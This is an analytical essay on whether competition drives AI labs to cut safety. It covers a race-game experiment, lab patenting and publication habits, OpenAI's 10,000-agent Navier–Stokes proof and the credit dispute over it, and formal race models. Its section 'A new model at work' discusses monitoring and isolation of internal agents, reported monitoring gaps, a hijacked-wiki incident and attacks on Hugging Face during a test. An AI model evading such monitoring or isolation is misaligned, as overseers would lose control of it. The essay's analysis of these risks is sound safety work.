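Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, built a game around the AI race argument. They paired volunteers online and asked each to play a company racing for "technological supremacy". In every round, each player chose Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round. Whoever had gone furthest won a prize worth £2, and players who tied split it.

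The winner could then lose everything she had earned in the game. The probability of this setback was the share of her moves that were Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version of the game. In the 90% version, a winner who chose Unsafe in half the rounds would face a 45% risk.

Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions in advance, and the data supported neither. They expected players to choose Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but among the 338 participants in the main analysis, 56% of moves were Unsafe in both versions. They also expected people's general appetite for risk, measured with a choice of gambles, to predict how they played, but it did not. A version they added later, with a maximum risk of 10%, produced more Unsafe play, at 64%.

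The rules may help to explain the first result, because some Unsafe play was profitable even when the stated maximum risk was high. Suppose a race lasts nine rounds, the maximum risk is 90% and the rival always plays Safe. A player who also always plays Safe will tie and collect half the prize. If she plays Unsafe just once, she wins the whole prize with only a 10% risk of a setback, and her expected earnings rise from 59 points to about 99.

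Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns. Players were more likely to choose Unsafe if their rival had just done so. Players who were ahead seemed less likely to choose it, and players who were behind seemed more likely to. The table gives a p-value for each pattern, which is the probability of seeing an association at least that strong by chance if no real association existed. Researchers usually want a p-value below 0.05.

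| Pattern | Main analysis | Main analysis, allowing for the player's first move | Preregistered analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| More Unsafe play after a rival's Unsafe move | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.057 |
| Less Unsafe play when ahead | 0.113 | 0.048 | 0.064 |

The finding that players respond to a rival's move is fairly robust. In the main analysis, players' odds of playing Unsafe were nearly twice as high when their rival had played Unsafe. In the preregistered analysis, which allowed for some pairs playing Unsafe more than others throughout, the odds were about a third higher, and the result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

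The effect of position is much weaker than the paper's title suggests. It crosses the threshold in only one of the three analyses. All three figures are for players in a pair that had just played Safe. For a player who had just played Unsafe against a Safe rival, the estimates add up to a small effect in the opposite direction. A simpler analysis that combined all situations found that players who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose Unsafe.

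Fernández Domingos and Han warn that neither pattern proves cause and effect, because each move depends on everything both players did before. Their simulation reproduces the broad pattern of play, but they chose its strategies after seeing the data, so the match adds little independent support. Because everyone in the experiment had a rival, it can show how people behave during a race but not whether they would have played more safely without one, which is the comparison Tiokhin and Derex made.

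### From proteins and games to AI labs

None of these studies measured machine learning, and Hill and Stein's survey did not include computer scientists. Hill and Stein expect competition to lower quality where coming second is costly and extra time reliably improves the work. They expect important projects to suffer most if researchers also agree on which projects are important. Machine learning plausibly fits this description, since researchers compete on shared benchmarks, and it takes time to repeat an experiment or check whether the test questions were in the training data. But this inference rests only on machine learning's resemblance to the conditions they describe, and it gives no estimate of how many errors haste causes.

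Simple counts, such as the number of submissions, would not show whether competing to be first makes researchers less careful. Machine-learning researchers often hurry to meet conference deadlines, but a researcher with no rival faces the same deadline. A growing number of submissions could mean fiercer competition or just more researchers. To separate the effect of rivalry from these other causes, someone would need a common measure of quality and a comparison group with less interest in being first, like the structural-genomics groups in biology.

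Evidence about research quality is only indirect evidence about safety. A biologist who skips a check risks publishing a worse structure under her own name, and anyone can look up its scores in the archive. But an AI lab that skips a safety test may still have a product that is just as attractive to customers, and outsiders may never learn that it skipped the test. Competition could therefore reduce safety work more than it reduces research quality, unless the lab has to pay for any harm its product causes.

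Hill and Stein mention an example closer to safety: in AstraZeneca's clinical trial of a COVID-19 vaccine, some volunteers accidentally received half doses, probably because of extreme time pressure. Scientists said the mistake reduced their confidence in the results. The company was working under medical regulation and had good reason to want a trial that regulators would trust, so time pressure can damage even tests that a company needs to pass.

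Later work in structural biology recovered 75% of the lost quality. That is reassuring about science, but it is weak evidence about AI accidents, which a lab may not be able to repair in the same way. A poor protein structure stays in the archive until someone replaces it, and the main losses are money and a few years. An AI lab can withdraw or correct a faulty model that runs on its own computers, but it cannot undo harm the model has already caused. If it has let people download the model, it cannot recall the copies.

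The games are further removed from AI research. Their players were students and online volunteers deciding alone, for a few dollars or pounds. A setback in the 2026 experiment hurt only the player who had taken the risk, so the game had no shared hazard, meaning a risk of disaster that falls on every developer and on outsiders, whoever causes it. Companies have lawyers, boards and reputations to protect, which may make them more careful than a volunteer, but they also compete for billions of dollars, which may make them less careful. The experiments make it plausible that a rival's presence or risky move changes how much care people take, but nobody can use a difference of seven percentage points in accuracy in a tile game to estimate how many safety tests developers would skip.

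## Do AI labs compete for papers, patents or releases?

Structural biologists race for scientific credit, and players in laboratory games race for small cash prizes. Whether AI labs behave like them depends partly on what the labs compete for. Competition for patents is the easiest to check because patent applications eventually become public.

### Who files the patents

WIPO's *Patent Trends Update in GenAI* (2026) counts patent families in generative AI, the kind that produces text, images and other content. A family is the set of applications and patents that cover one invention, sometimes in several countries. About 14,000 of these families became public in 2023, 18,862 in 2024 and 37,808 in 2025. More became public in 2024 and 2025 than in the previous ten years combined.

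The largest owner is SoftBank, a Japanese telecommunications and investment company, with 2,985 patent families. It filed nearly all of them in 2023, and they became public in 2025, accounting for about 16% of that year's increase. Three Chinese companies follow: Tencent (2,702), the insurer Ping An (2,240) and Baidu (1,902). Google's parent company Alphabet is the largest American owner, with 1,083 families, slightly fewer than State Grid, a Chinese electricity utility. When WIPO released the figures in July 2026, its director general pointed out that finance, telecommunications and infrastructure companies now file alongside technology companies.

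Apart from Google, the frontier labs hardly appear. IFI Claims' *Inventing AI* (2026), from a company that sells patent data, gives these numbers of applications for 2025, covering all kinds of AI:

| Company | Worldwide | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Samsung | 2,162 | 682 |
| Google | 1,672 | 671 |
| OpenAI | 35 | 27 |
| Anthropic | 8 | 7 |
| DeepSeek | 0 | 0 |
| xAI | 0 | 0 |

Samsung is a huge manufacturer that patents many kinds of products, so size explains part of the gap. But cost can hardly be what stops the labs from filing. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion, and a US patent application costs a few thousand dollars in official fees, plus legal fees. SoftBank, the biggest owner of generative-AI patents, is also one of the largest backers of OpenAI, which files very few.

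A patent race requires several companies to pursue the same invention, so growth in patents does not by itself prove that one is happening. A patent applies only where it is granted, so a Chinese patent does not stop an American lab from using the method in the United States. Only about 9% of the patent families published in 2025 had appeared in more than one jurisdiction, though WIPO cautions that many of these families are recent and that applicants often file in more countries later.

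### Why the counts disagree

Patent offices usually publish an application 18 months after it is first filed, so most patent families that became public in 2025 were first filed between mid-2023 and mid-2024, during the rush that followed OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022. An application first filed in June 2025 would normally stay secret until December 2026. IFI Claims published its 2025 figures before then, so they probably either count applications that became public in 2025 or omit many that were filed that year. Outsiders would not know yet if the frontier labs had started patenting far more of their work in 2026.

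Analysts also disagree about which patents count as AI. WIPO found more than 435,000 AI patent families published in 2025 and classed 8.7% of them, or about 38,000, as generative AI. IFI Claims found 209,518 AI applications and classed 23%, or about 48,000, as generative. IFI's total was about half of WIPO's, but its generative count was higher, even though WIPO drew partly on IFI's data.

Patent counts for a single company also vary. *What Is OpenAI Actually Patenting?* (2026), from the patent analysis firm PatentVest, found that OpenAI had 69 patent families in July 2026. OpenAI had filed 49 itself and acquired the other 20 by buying a chip startup and a database company. Some families repeat the same invention in different forms, so PatentVest put the number of distinct inventions at about 35. *OpenAI Patents*, from another firm, GreyB, counts 140 individual patents in 75 families.

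WIPO and IFI Claims both give a figure of 35 for OpenAI, but WIPO describes it as the company's entire patent portfolio in late 2025, and IFI as one year's applications. Both can be right only if OpenAI had filed nothing earlier, but it already owned several patents in 2024.

Lumenci's *Anthropic Patent Portfolio Analysis* found 61 Anthropic patents in September 2025. PatentVest found about 17 patent families and reported that Anthropic had filed only about one of them itself. Most of the others were older patents it had acquired, some originally from IBM.

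These disagreements matter little for the comparison with the big filers. Even 75 families, the highest count for OpenAI, is 2.5% of SoftBank's total.

### Why a lab might prefer secrecy

A lab trains its models on its own computers, and outsiders see only the finished product. If OpenAI patented a training method and a rival copied it, OpenAI might never find out, and would struggle to prove it in court. A patent on a feature that customers can see is much easier to enforce.

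A claim in one of OpenAI's patents shows why infringement can be hard to detect. IPKat's *OpenAI's large language model (LLM) patents*, a 2024 post on an intellectual property blog, quotes the claim and explains that a product infringes it only if it has every feature listed. The claim covers a method in which a model writes text from a user's instructions, replaces part of the text in response to new instructions, and is then trained further using what it wrote. A rival's writing tool that did everything except the further training would not infringe this claim, and outsiders could not easily tell whether the model had been trained that way.

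Patenting a method also means publishing it, so rivals can read about it even in countries where the patent does not apply. The disclosure can be limited, because an applicant does not have to publish its code, and IPKat found that OpenAI described its architectures and training methods only broadly. But a lab that files a patent on a training method nobody else has thought of still reveals something about it to rivals.

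IPWatchdog's *Global AI Patent Grants Top 100,000 for First Time* notes that AI inventions still face challenges in the United States under Section 101 of the patent statute, which determines what kinds of invention can be patented. These challenges may be easing, since the US patent office (USPTO) says it has welcomed more applications under new guidance and a recent precedent, *Desjardins*.

Patents are also slow to obtain. An ordinary American application takes roughly 30 months, according to Schermerhorn (2025), and the owner cannot enforce a patent until the patent office grants it. A training method may well be obsolete by then.

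Secrecy does not explain every gap in OpenAI's patent portfolio. PatentVest points out that OpenAI published its work on training models from human feedback, and on how models improve with size, without patenting either, and that it is now too late to do so. Elon Musk, who founded xAI, dislikes patents and once told the television host Jay Leno that they "are for the weak".

Outsiders have mostly inferred the labs' strategies from their patent filings. WIPO takes OpenAI's small patent portfolio as a sign that it relies on trade secrets and speed. In Axios' *Patents for AI agents accelerate*, a manager at IFI Claims says that some companies build large portfolios, some hold a few defensive patents, and others rely more on trade secrets. Neither source quotes a lab explaining why it files so few patents.

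### What OpenAI patents

OpenAI's patents mostly cover parts of its products that a competitor could see and copy, such as ways of editing text inside a document, turning text into video, clicking around a computer screen and charging less for repeated input. PatentVest's table puts six of the patents under training, scaling and safety. Elsewhere, PatentVest describes a patent on a way to train a model to operate a computer, using videos labelled by another model. Its claim that no OpenAI patent covers a model's architecture, its basic training or the methods that make it behave as intended is therefore too strong.

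OpenAI filed its patent on Canvas, a writing tool, three days before the tool appeared. It filed four of its video patents on February 14, 2024, the day before it announced its video model, Sora. The launches probably set the filing deadlines, since revealing an invention before filing can destroy the right to a European patent. If OpenAI had been racing rivals to the patent office, it would probably have filed as soon as each invention was ready, rather than just before launch. Filing a day before an announcement also gives a company almost none of the extra testing time that an earlier filing could have allowed.

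OpenAI has paid to get some patents quickly. By August 2024, the US patent office had granted it nine, some within nine or ten months of filing. World IP Review's *OpenAI's unconventional IP strategy for ChatGPT* reports that OpenAI used Track One, a fast-track scheme the office introduced in 2011. AIPLA, an association of intellectual property lawyers, says the office aims to reach a final decision under the scheme within 12 months on average. Schermerhorn reported that in 2025 large companies paid an extra $4,515 to use it and typically received a first response in 2.7 months instead of 23.1.

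Track One does not help a company beat a rival to a patent, because under first-to-file rules the filing date decides who wins, however long the examination takes. A quick grant does let the owner sue sooner, and IPKat guessed that OpenAI wanted either to enforce its patents or to use them as leverage in licensing talks. The grant also makes the patent public, often well before the 18 months at which applications are normally published, so a company that mainly wanted to hide its methods would not use Track One.

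OpenAI has since pledged to use its patents only defensively. The pledge appears in *Our approach to patents* (2025) and was already public in October 2024. It does not protect anyone who threatens OpenAI with a claim, helps someone else do so, or engages in "activities that harm us or our users". That last exception could cover a great deal. In *The Substance of OpenAI’s Patent Pledge?*, Crouch (2024) thought the pledge's ambiguities might make it more a public relations move than a real commitment. Syracuse University College of Law's *Professor Shubha Ghosh Discusses OpenAI’s Recent Patent Pledge* reports Ghosh's view that the pledge's legal force is unclear and that OpenAI can still enforce its copyrights, trade secrets and contracts.

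If OpenAI keeps its patent pledge, a rival that loses a patent to it can keep using the invention, so the benefit of filing first is much smaller than in the standard economic models.

### Holding back papers

A lab that cared most about being first to publish would release its results as soon as they were ready. Google DeepMind used to be among the field's most prominent publishers, producing 12% of the most-cited AI papers in 2022, according to Sifted, a European technology news site. But in April 2025 the Financial Times reported that the lab had imposed a six-month embargo on some generative-AI papers it considered strategic.

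Seven current and former DeepMind scientists told a newspaper that the company had introduced stricter vetting and more bureaucracy to protect its edge, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* adds that the lab blocked some papers entirely. Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, reports that the new rules made it particularly hard to publish work that might expose weaknesses in Google's products or reveal valuable techniques. DeepMind replied at the time that it remained committed to publishing research.

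The 2017 paper *Attention Is All You Need*, by eight researchers, introduced the Transformer, a design for processing text and other data efficiently. According to Márquez's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models*, Google used the design in its search engine, and OpenAI used it to build GPT, the family of models behind ChatGPT. ChatGPT's success surprised Google, which declared a "code red". Google had got credit for the Transformer but then had to catch up with a rival that had used its published work. One DeepMind researcher told the Financial Times that they could not imagine the lab publishing the Transformer paper now.

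A lab that waits six months to publish runs a large risk of losing priority. If a rival has a 10% chance each month of publishing the same result, the chance of losing priority during the embargo is about 47%. DeepMind apparently accepts this risk for the papers its rivals would find most useful. But the embargo covers only some of its work, and a lab that publishes after six months still wants some of the credit. The delay doesn't necessarily mean more checking of the results, since the reviewers are looking for commercial secrets.

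Like DeepMind, other labs have become more private. Semafor's *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress* reports that AI companies now withhold research they might once have shared.

### Did the publication rules drive researchers away?

If researchers value priority more than their employers do, strict publication rules should make some of them leave. Zeki Data, a British firm that tracks technical staff, found a change in that direction at DeepMind, Nolan reported in August 2026. DeepMind hired about 12 researchers and advanced engineers for each one who left in the second quarter of 2023, and about two by the third quarter of 2026. Zeki's founder said the decline coincided with the tighter publication rules.

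That is weak evidence that the rules caused it. The comparison starts almost two years before the Financial Times report, and two endpoints cannot show whether departures increased after the rules changed. Current and former staff gave Nolan several other explanations: large cash offers from rivals, frustration with Google's position in the AI race, low morale, and the chance to own stock in OpenAI or Anthropic before those companies went public. One former engineer had a broader grievance than delayed papers, complaining that people who had joined a research lab were suddenly asked to build products.

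Where the leavers went doesn't fit the explanation very well either. In the year to August 2026, 25% of them went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. Someone who mainly wanted to publish freely would have had little reason to choose OpenAI, which keeps much of its technical work secret.

A better test would compare researchers whose papers fell under the embargo with colleagues in other fields. Zeki's breakdown by specialism comes closest to this. Experts in language models and systems that combine text with images or sound made up 19.2% of the people who left DeepMind and 15.6% of those who joined. If roughly twice as many people joined as left, DeepMind still gained such experts overall and only their share of the staff fell, though Nolan calls this a net loss. Rival labs also want to hire these experts most, so even this pattern could have more to do with money than with publishing.

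### Which race each organisation is in

Large manufacturers and platform companies come closest to racing for patents. Samsung, Huawei and Google each filed more than 1,600 AI applications in 2025, and a company that loses an important patent to another may have to design around it or pay for a licence. Many of the inventions have little to do with the dangers of frontier models. State Grid's filings, for example, cover uses such as running the electricity network efficiently and predicting when equipment will need maintenance.

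Academics and junior researchers have the strongest reasons to race for publication, because their careers depend on papers. Hill and Stein measured the penalty for being scooped in structural biology. Nobody has done the same for machine learning, but the incentives look similar. Frontier labs also compete for credit when they can gain prestige without revealing much, for example by racing to announce mathematical results.

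Frontier labs compete over releases of their main products. Google declared a "code red" after ChatGPT launched. OpenAI declared its own at the end of 2025 in response to a Gemini model from Google, according to Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026). By August 2026 Google was behind again. Fortune (2026) reported that Gemini 3.5 Pro had missed three release deadlines while OpenAI and Anthropic gained ground. Three DeepMind engineers blamed the company for not prioritizing coding ability.

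Labs also want technical leads they can use privately. According to Mowshowitz's summary of the S-1 that Anthropic filed in October 2026 before selling shares to the public, the company will lose to its rivals unless it succeeds in using AI to build better AI. A lab could gain such a lead from a model it never releases. The lead may not last long, since rivals can make the same discovery or hire the people who made it.

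The desire to publish or patent first poorly explains why frontier AI labs hurry. OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI file too few patent applications for filing deadlines to govern their research, and DeepMind deliberately delays some of its most valuable papers. Google files many patent applications, but filing one does not require it to release anything.

The broader argument about racing could still be right, but its defenders have to show instead that releasing first, or having the best model in-house, brings enough reward to make a lab cut its safety work. The two code reds suggest that executives believe the reward is large. They may be wrong, as structural biologists were about how much being scooped would hurt them, but a mistaken belief can still make a lab hurry.

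## How did AI labs race for credit in mathematics?

A mathematical proof can bring an AI lab prestige by showing what its model can do, while revealing little about how the lab trained it. In 2024 Google DeepMind announced that its model AlphaProof had solved three difficult competition problems, but its methods did not appear in a journal until more than a year later, according to Scientific American. A company can also take credit collectively. When an OpenAI model settled a famous geometry problem in May 2026, the paper named only "OpenAI" as its author. Computational Complexity's *Authorship in the AI Age* (2026) reports that OpenAI researcher Sébastien Bubeck considered the result an achievement of the whole company.

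Two labs had already competed over timing at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems, enough for a gold medal. OpenAI announced its result on July 19, the day of the closing ceremony, without official marking, relying instead on former medallists it had recruited. DeepMind announced on July 21, after the contest's coordinators had marked its solutions. DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, said the lab had waited because the organisers wanted the students to have their recognition first. OpenAI's Noam Brown replied that an organiser had asked the company only to wait until the ceremony was over.

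### A rumour and 10,000 agents

A much larger contest took place in September 2026. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For about 90 years, nobody knew whether the equations allow a fluid that starts out moving smoothly to reach infinite speed in a finite time, which mathematicians call a blow-up. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute made the question one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million. The Euler equations describe a fluid without friction, and researchers often work on both sets of equations. A "forced" version of either problem includes an outside push on the fluid, such as from a propeller.

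Tristan Buckmaster, a professor at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had spent almost a year on related problems with help from several AI models, including OpenAI's. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, dates their breakthrough to August 15. By August 22 they had a proof that the Euler equations can blow up under a smooth force, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. They had verified it in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. But the AI-written text was barely readable, so they began rewriting it for other mathematicians.

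OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives the company's account. Since August 28, OpenAI had been training a new internal model, which already outperformed all its predecessors on the company's benchmarks. On Tuesday, September 1, staff heard a rumour that someone had solved two Millennium problems. They set groups of agents to work on every open Millennium problem and some easier problems. In about 50 hours, nearly 100 agents found that the Euler equations can blow up even without an outside force.

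OpenAI then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler proof. Staff used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the others. When a further-trained version of the model became available partway through, they switched the agents to it.

On Saturday, September 5, about 88 hours after the first agents started, a group of agents, roughly 10,000 of them running at once, proved that the Navier–Stokes equations can blow up under a smooth force. This settled the prize problem, since the official wording allows such a force. Another OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra, took 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean and verify it. OpenAI contacted the two mathematicians on Sunday. The pair published their results just before midnight on Monday, September 7, and OpenAI announced its proof about 12 hours later.

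OpenAI was responding to a false rumour about a rival's result. Buckmaster and Alpöge had solved the forced Euler problem and had an unverified proof for an easier version of Navier–Stokes, but they hadn't solved a Millennium problem. Structural biologists similarly overestimate their chances of being scooped. Sam Altman later wrote that his staff had heard that Anthropic's models had solved one of the problems and "were curious if ours could do it too". Bubeck estimated that the computing cost several million dollars, more than the prize. OpenAI said it did not intend to claim the prize and wanted to show how quickly its models were improving.

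The threat to Buckmaster and Alpöge was real, and it led them to sacrifice readability but not error checking. Buckmaster says he told an OpenAI mathematician on September 3 that the pair had decided against rushing out a Lean certificate with an unpolished paper. Four days later they did roughly that. Buckmaster called the Euler paper "AI slop" and apologised for it. But Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) reports that they held back their result on the easier version of Navier–Stokes because its Lean verification was unfinished.

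### Who deserved the credit?

OpenAI says it contacted the pair because it believed they had also solved Navier–Stokes. It offered to release the two results together and to recognise the pair's priority in a joint announcement. It then learned that they had solved forced Euler. OpenAI acknowledges that they were the first to do so, but claims priority for Navier–Stokes.

Buckmaster describes the talks very differently. He says OpenAI made two offers. Under the first, he and Alpöge could post their Euler result a day before OpenAI posted Navier–Stokes. Under the second, Buckmaster alone could write the Navier–Stokes paper after the Euler result was posted, and acknowledge that OpenAI's model had found the proof. He says Bubeck twice said he wanted Alpöge removed as an author. When Buckmaster said he would go public, Bubeck allegedly asked, "Why would you ruin your career?" Buckmaster declined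 both offers.

Bubeck replied that he had never tried to take Alpöge's name off Alpöge's own work, according to TNW's *OpenAI’s Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit*. He said he had objected only to an Anthropic employee becoming an author of OpenAI's proof, and that the pair had admitted using internal Anthropic models on Euler. He apologised for the remark about Buckmaster's career, which he said he had retracted immediately. Altman backed him. Both sides are describing private conversations that nobody independent has examined.

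They also disagree about whether the pair's work influenced OpenAI's. Buckmaster alleges that OpenAI turned to forcing, a part of the problem that few people were studying, after hearing what he and Alpöge were doing. Bubeck denied this in a press briefing reported in Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*. He said OpenAI's model had solved Euler by completely different means, although its Navier–Stokes proof used a method similar to the pair's.

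The similarity has an innocent explanation. Both teams relied heavily on the forcing approach that two Spanish mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, had developed in published work. By 2023 the two mathematicians had found a blow-up in a version of the Euler equations, but the force in their construction was not smooth. OpenAI says it gave different groups of agents every official version of the Navier–Stokes problem, and the agents could search a stored copy of the internet.

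Buckmaster says he and Alpöge put all their drafts into Codex. OpenAI says nobody accessed the pair's data to solve the problem, but that it "cannot rule out" that anonymised data from their use of its products helped improve its models. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* reports that OpenAI doesn't train on data from business customers by default, while people with personal ChatGPT accounts have to opt out. A lab that sells research tools can therefore end up competing with its customers, who have reason to worry about what it learns from them.

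OpenAI's account partly supports Buckmaster on a smaller point, how much the staff helped the model. Bubeck had told Alpöge that the model produced the proof "with very little human input". The staff may have contributed no mathematics, since Bubeck says none of them had research-level expertise in fluids. But they chose the practice problems, moved agents between tasks and passed ideas from one group to another.

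### Results that arrive together

On July 23, 2026, two teams submitted proofs of the same result in quantum cryptography three hours and 18 minutes apart. Scientific American's *Two research efforts gave AI the same open problem* reports that members of both teams had heard the question at the same talk, and that both teams used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra. The teams later discussed combining their papers. One of the researchers, Prabhanjan Ananth, said that when people encounter an open problem, they now first check whether the model can solve it.

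This makes secrecy less useful to anyone who wants time to finish a paper. A mathematician with an unpublished proof used to have some protection, because a rival who heard about it would still need months or years to find one. Willison suggests that a rumour of a solution might now be enough for someone to spend millions of dollars trying to get there first.

Two labs released proofs of the same theorem on November 23, 2026. The theorem concerns the determinant and the permanent, two quantities calculated from a square grid of numbers. Their formulas are identical except that the determinant gives some terms a minus sign. Computers can calculate the determinant quickly. Since the late 1970s, computer scientists had conjectured that no equally efficient method using only addition and multiplication exists for the permanent. This conjecture, written VP ≠ VNP, is an algebraic relative of P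 ≠ NP, the most famous open problem in computer science.

Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reports that Anthropic released its proof first and OpenAI followed later the same day. For an *n* × *n* grid, with *c* a positive constant, they proved that the number of operations must grow at least this fast:

| Lab | Minimum number of operations |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | exp(*c* (log *n*)^(4/3)) |
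| OpenAI | exp(*c* (log *n*)^(5/4)) |

Both bounds exceed any fixed power of *n*, which is all the conjecture requires, but Anthropic's is stronger. The best known method takes about 2^*n* operations, far more than either bound. In Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow called Anthropic's proof the field's most important result of the year so far.

OpenAI probably had its own proof, or was close to one, when Anthropic published. The two proofs use similar techniques, but OpenAI's result was weaker, and someone adapting Anthropic's proof would have had little reason to settle for a weaker result. If OpenAI did have a proof ready, publishing within hours was sensible. As in structural biology, a lab that has just lost a race can still protect much of its credit by publishing immediately, but this leaves no time to improve the paper.

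### What a proof checker leaves undone

Haste can lead to wrong results in most sciences, but Lean largely removes that danger from mathematics. TNW's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* points out that once a lab publishes a Lean proof, anyone can check it without having to trust the lab. A person still has to confirm that the statement in Lean matches the one mathematicians wanted to prove, but this is usually far less work than reading the whole argument.

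The protection applies only if the lab waits for the check before publishing. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released a large batch of mathematical papers, 712 by Fortnow's count. Only some came with Lean proofs, according to Computational Complexity's *Complexity and Lean* (2026). One paper without a Lean proof showed that random choices add no power to computers with very little memory. OpenAI added the Lean proof within about nine days.

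Lean also doesn't make a proof readable. The October batch included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which says that for many problems, no fast method can find even a good approximate answer. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, found the paper "so horribly written that it's impossible to read it without AI help". Her husband quotes her in *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) and adds that humans had apparently understood almost none of the new proofs yet.

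But racing cannot be the only cause of bad writing. OpenAI released that batch on the recommendation of an advisory group that included distinguished mathematicians, and Aaronson mentions no rival about to publish. People also write bad first drafts. In *Reading Messy Proofs* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow recalls spending many hours as a student decoding a handwritten proof, then realizing he had checked every step without grasping the idea.

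On September 11, three days after OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published a declaration about how AI companies are affecting their field. *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026) gives the full text. The medallists accepted that AI can solve major problems, but objected to companies using famous problems as benchmarks, because mathematicians value a solution mainly for the understanding that comes with it.

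The medallists explained that mathematicians normally spend a long time discussing and simplifying a major proof, until students can learn it from a textbook. AI companies often announce solutions "in a rush, leaving no time for a proper writeup", for identifying the new methods or for citing earlier work. The medallists warned that this raises questions of plagiarism, and that ideas from AI will never reach their full potential unless mathematicians are willing to develop them. Tao regretted that the medallists had also hurried, leaving no time to consult more widely.

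More than 7,000 people had signed the declaration by September 18, when Proofs and Prompts published two critical replies in *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). Timothy Nguyen, a researcher at Google DeepMind, argued that mathematicians already build on theorems they haven't fully digested, and that verified machine proofs will add to what they can use. M. Levent Doğan, a mathematician in Munich, agreed that understanding matters most but thought the medallists had not been critical enough of their own profession. He wrote that universities and journals have for decades rewarded people for producing results, so it would be strange to blame machines for becoming good at it.

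Doğan's criticism also applies to priority, since mathematicians competed to be first long before AI companies did. But the companies can now produce proofs much faster than people can absorb them. Some of the damage can be repaired. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #196*, reports that after Claude and Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, another Millennium problem, Anthropic shortened its Lean proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. People may still not understand the shorter proof, and nobody has yet measured how much understanding mathematicians have lost or will recover.

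### A new model at work

The Navier–Stokes effort also matters for safety, because OpenAI used a very new model on a large scale. The model had been in training for only four days when staff heard the rumour, and OpenAI described it as significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra. Within the week, about 10,000 copies were working together, exchanging messages and running code. The attacks on Hugging Face earlier that summer had also happened during an internal test.

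OpenAI says it kept strict safeguards in place throughout, including monitoring and isolation, the same ones it uses for all its evaluations of frontier models. Brown said the model ran on computer clusters with heightened security and had no live web access. No source reports that the agents escaped or caused any harm.

OpenAI's account doesn't describe any safety tests it ran before launching the agents. It mentions the model's benchmark results, but these measure ability and don't show whether a model will stay within its instructions. The company may have run safety tests without mentioning them, or may have regarded the mathematics as part of its testing. Outsiders can't tell from its account whether the rumour shortened any safety work.

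They also have to take OpenAI's word about the monitoring. Brown acknowledged that the company used to monitor models only in deployment, not during evaluations, and that no monitoring system had caught an earlier incident involving a hijacked German wiki. An outside review found gaps in the monitoring of OpenAI's internal agents as of July 2026, though OpenAI may have closed them by September.

The rumour clearly affected the timing and direction of the work. OpenAI says it was prompted by both the rumour and the sudden improvement in its model, so it might well have tried the same problems later without the rumour. Competing for credit led it to use the model on this scale sooner. Starting early added little risk if the safeguards were adequate, but if they were not, the race exposed people to a risk while the model was still inside the lab, before any decision about release.

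The competition also gave outsiders evidence of how fast AI was improving. Forty-two mathematicians who are Fellows of the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, wrote to its president on September 16 to warn about the speed of AI development. In *Open letter from Fellows of the Royal Society on AI existential risk*, Green (2026) explained that people often dismiss such warnings as company hype, but that mathematicians could now see the progress for themselves.

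## What do models of an AI race predict?

Researchers have used AI race models to study how much danger racing adds, which cannot be judged from a single episode such as the Navier–Stokes race. In these models, developers trade safety for speed to finish first. The models resemble older ones of patent races, except that the winner may cause a disaster.

### A race in one equation

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model *n* teams trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s* and otherwise works as intended.

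A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely and 0 if anyone causes a disaster. If a rival wins safely, the team's payoff is 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 the team does not mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster.

In the simplest version, no team knows its own capability or any other team's. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the real situation in 2013, because researchers knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. Since the teams have no information that distinguishes them, all *n* teams choose the same level of safety, and each wins with probability 1/*n*.

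To find that level, suppose that one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. On average, winning is worth *s* to the team and losing is worth *s*(1 − *e*), so it gains *se* whenever it takes a win from a rival. The expected gain from the cut is therefore ε*se*/μ. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in that case a disaster is now more likely by ε, which costs it ε/*n*. The team has no reason to change its safety when the gain and the cost are equal:

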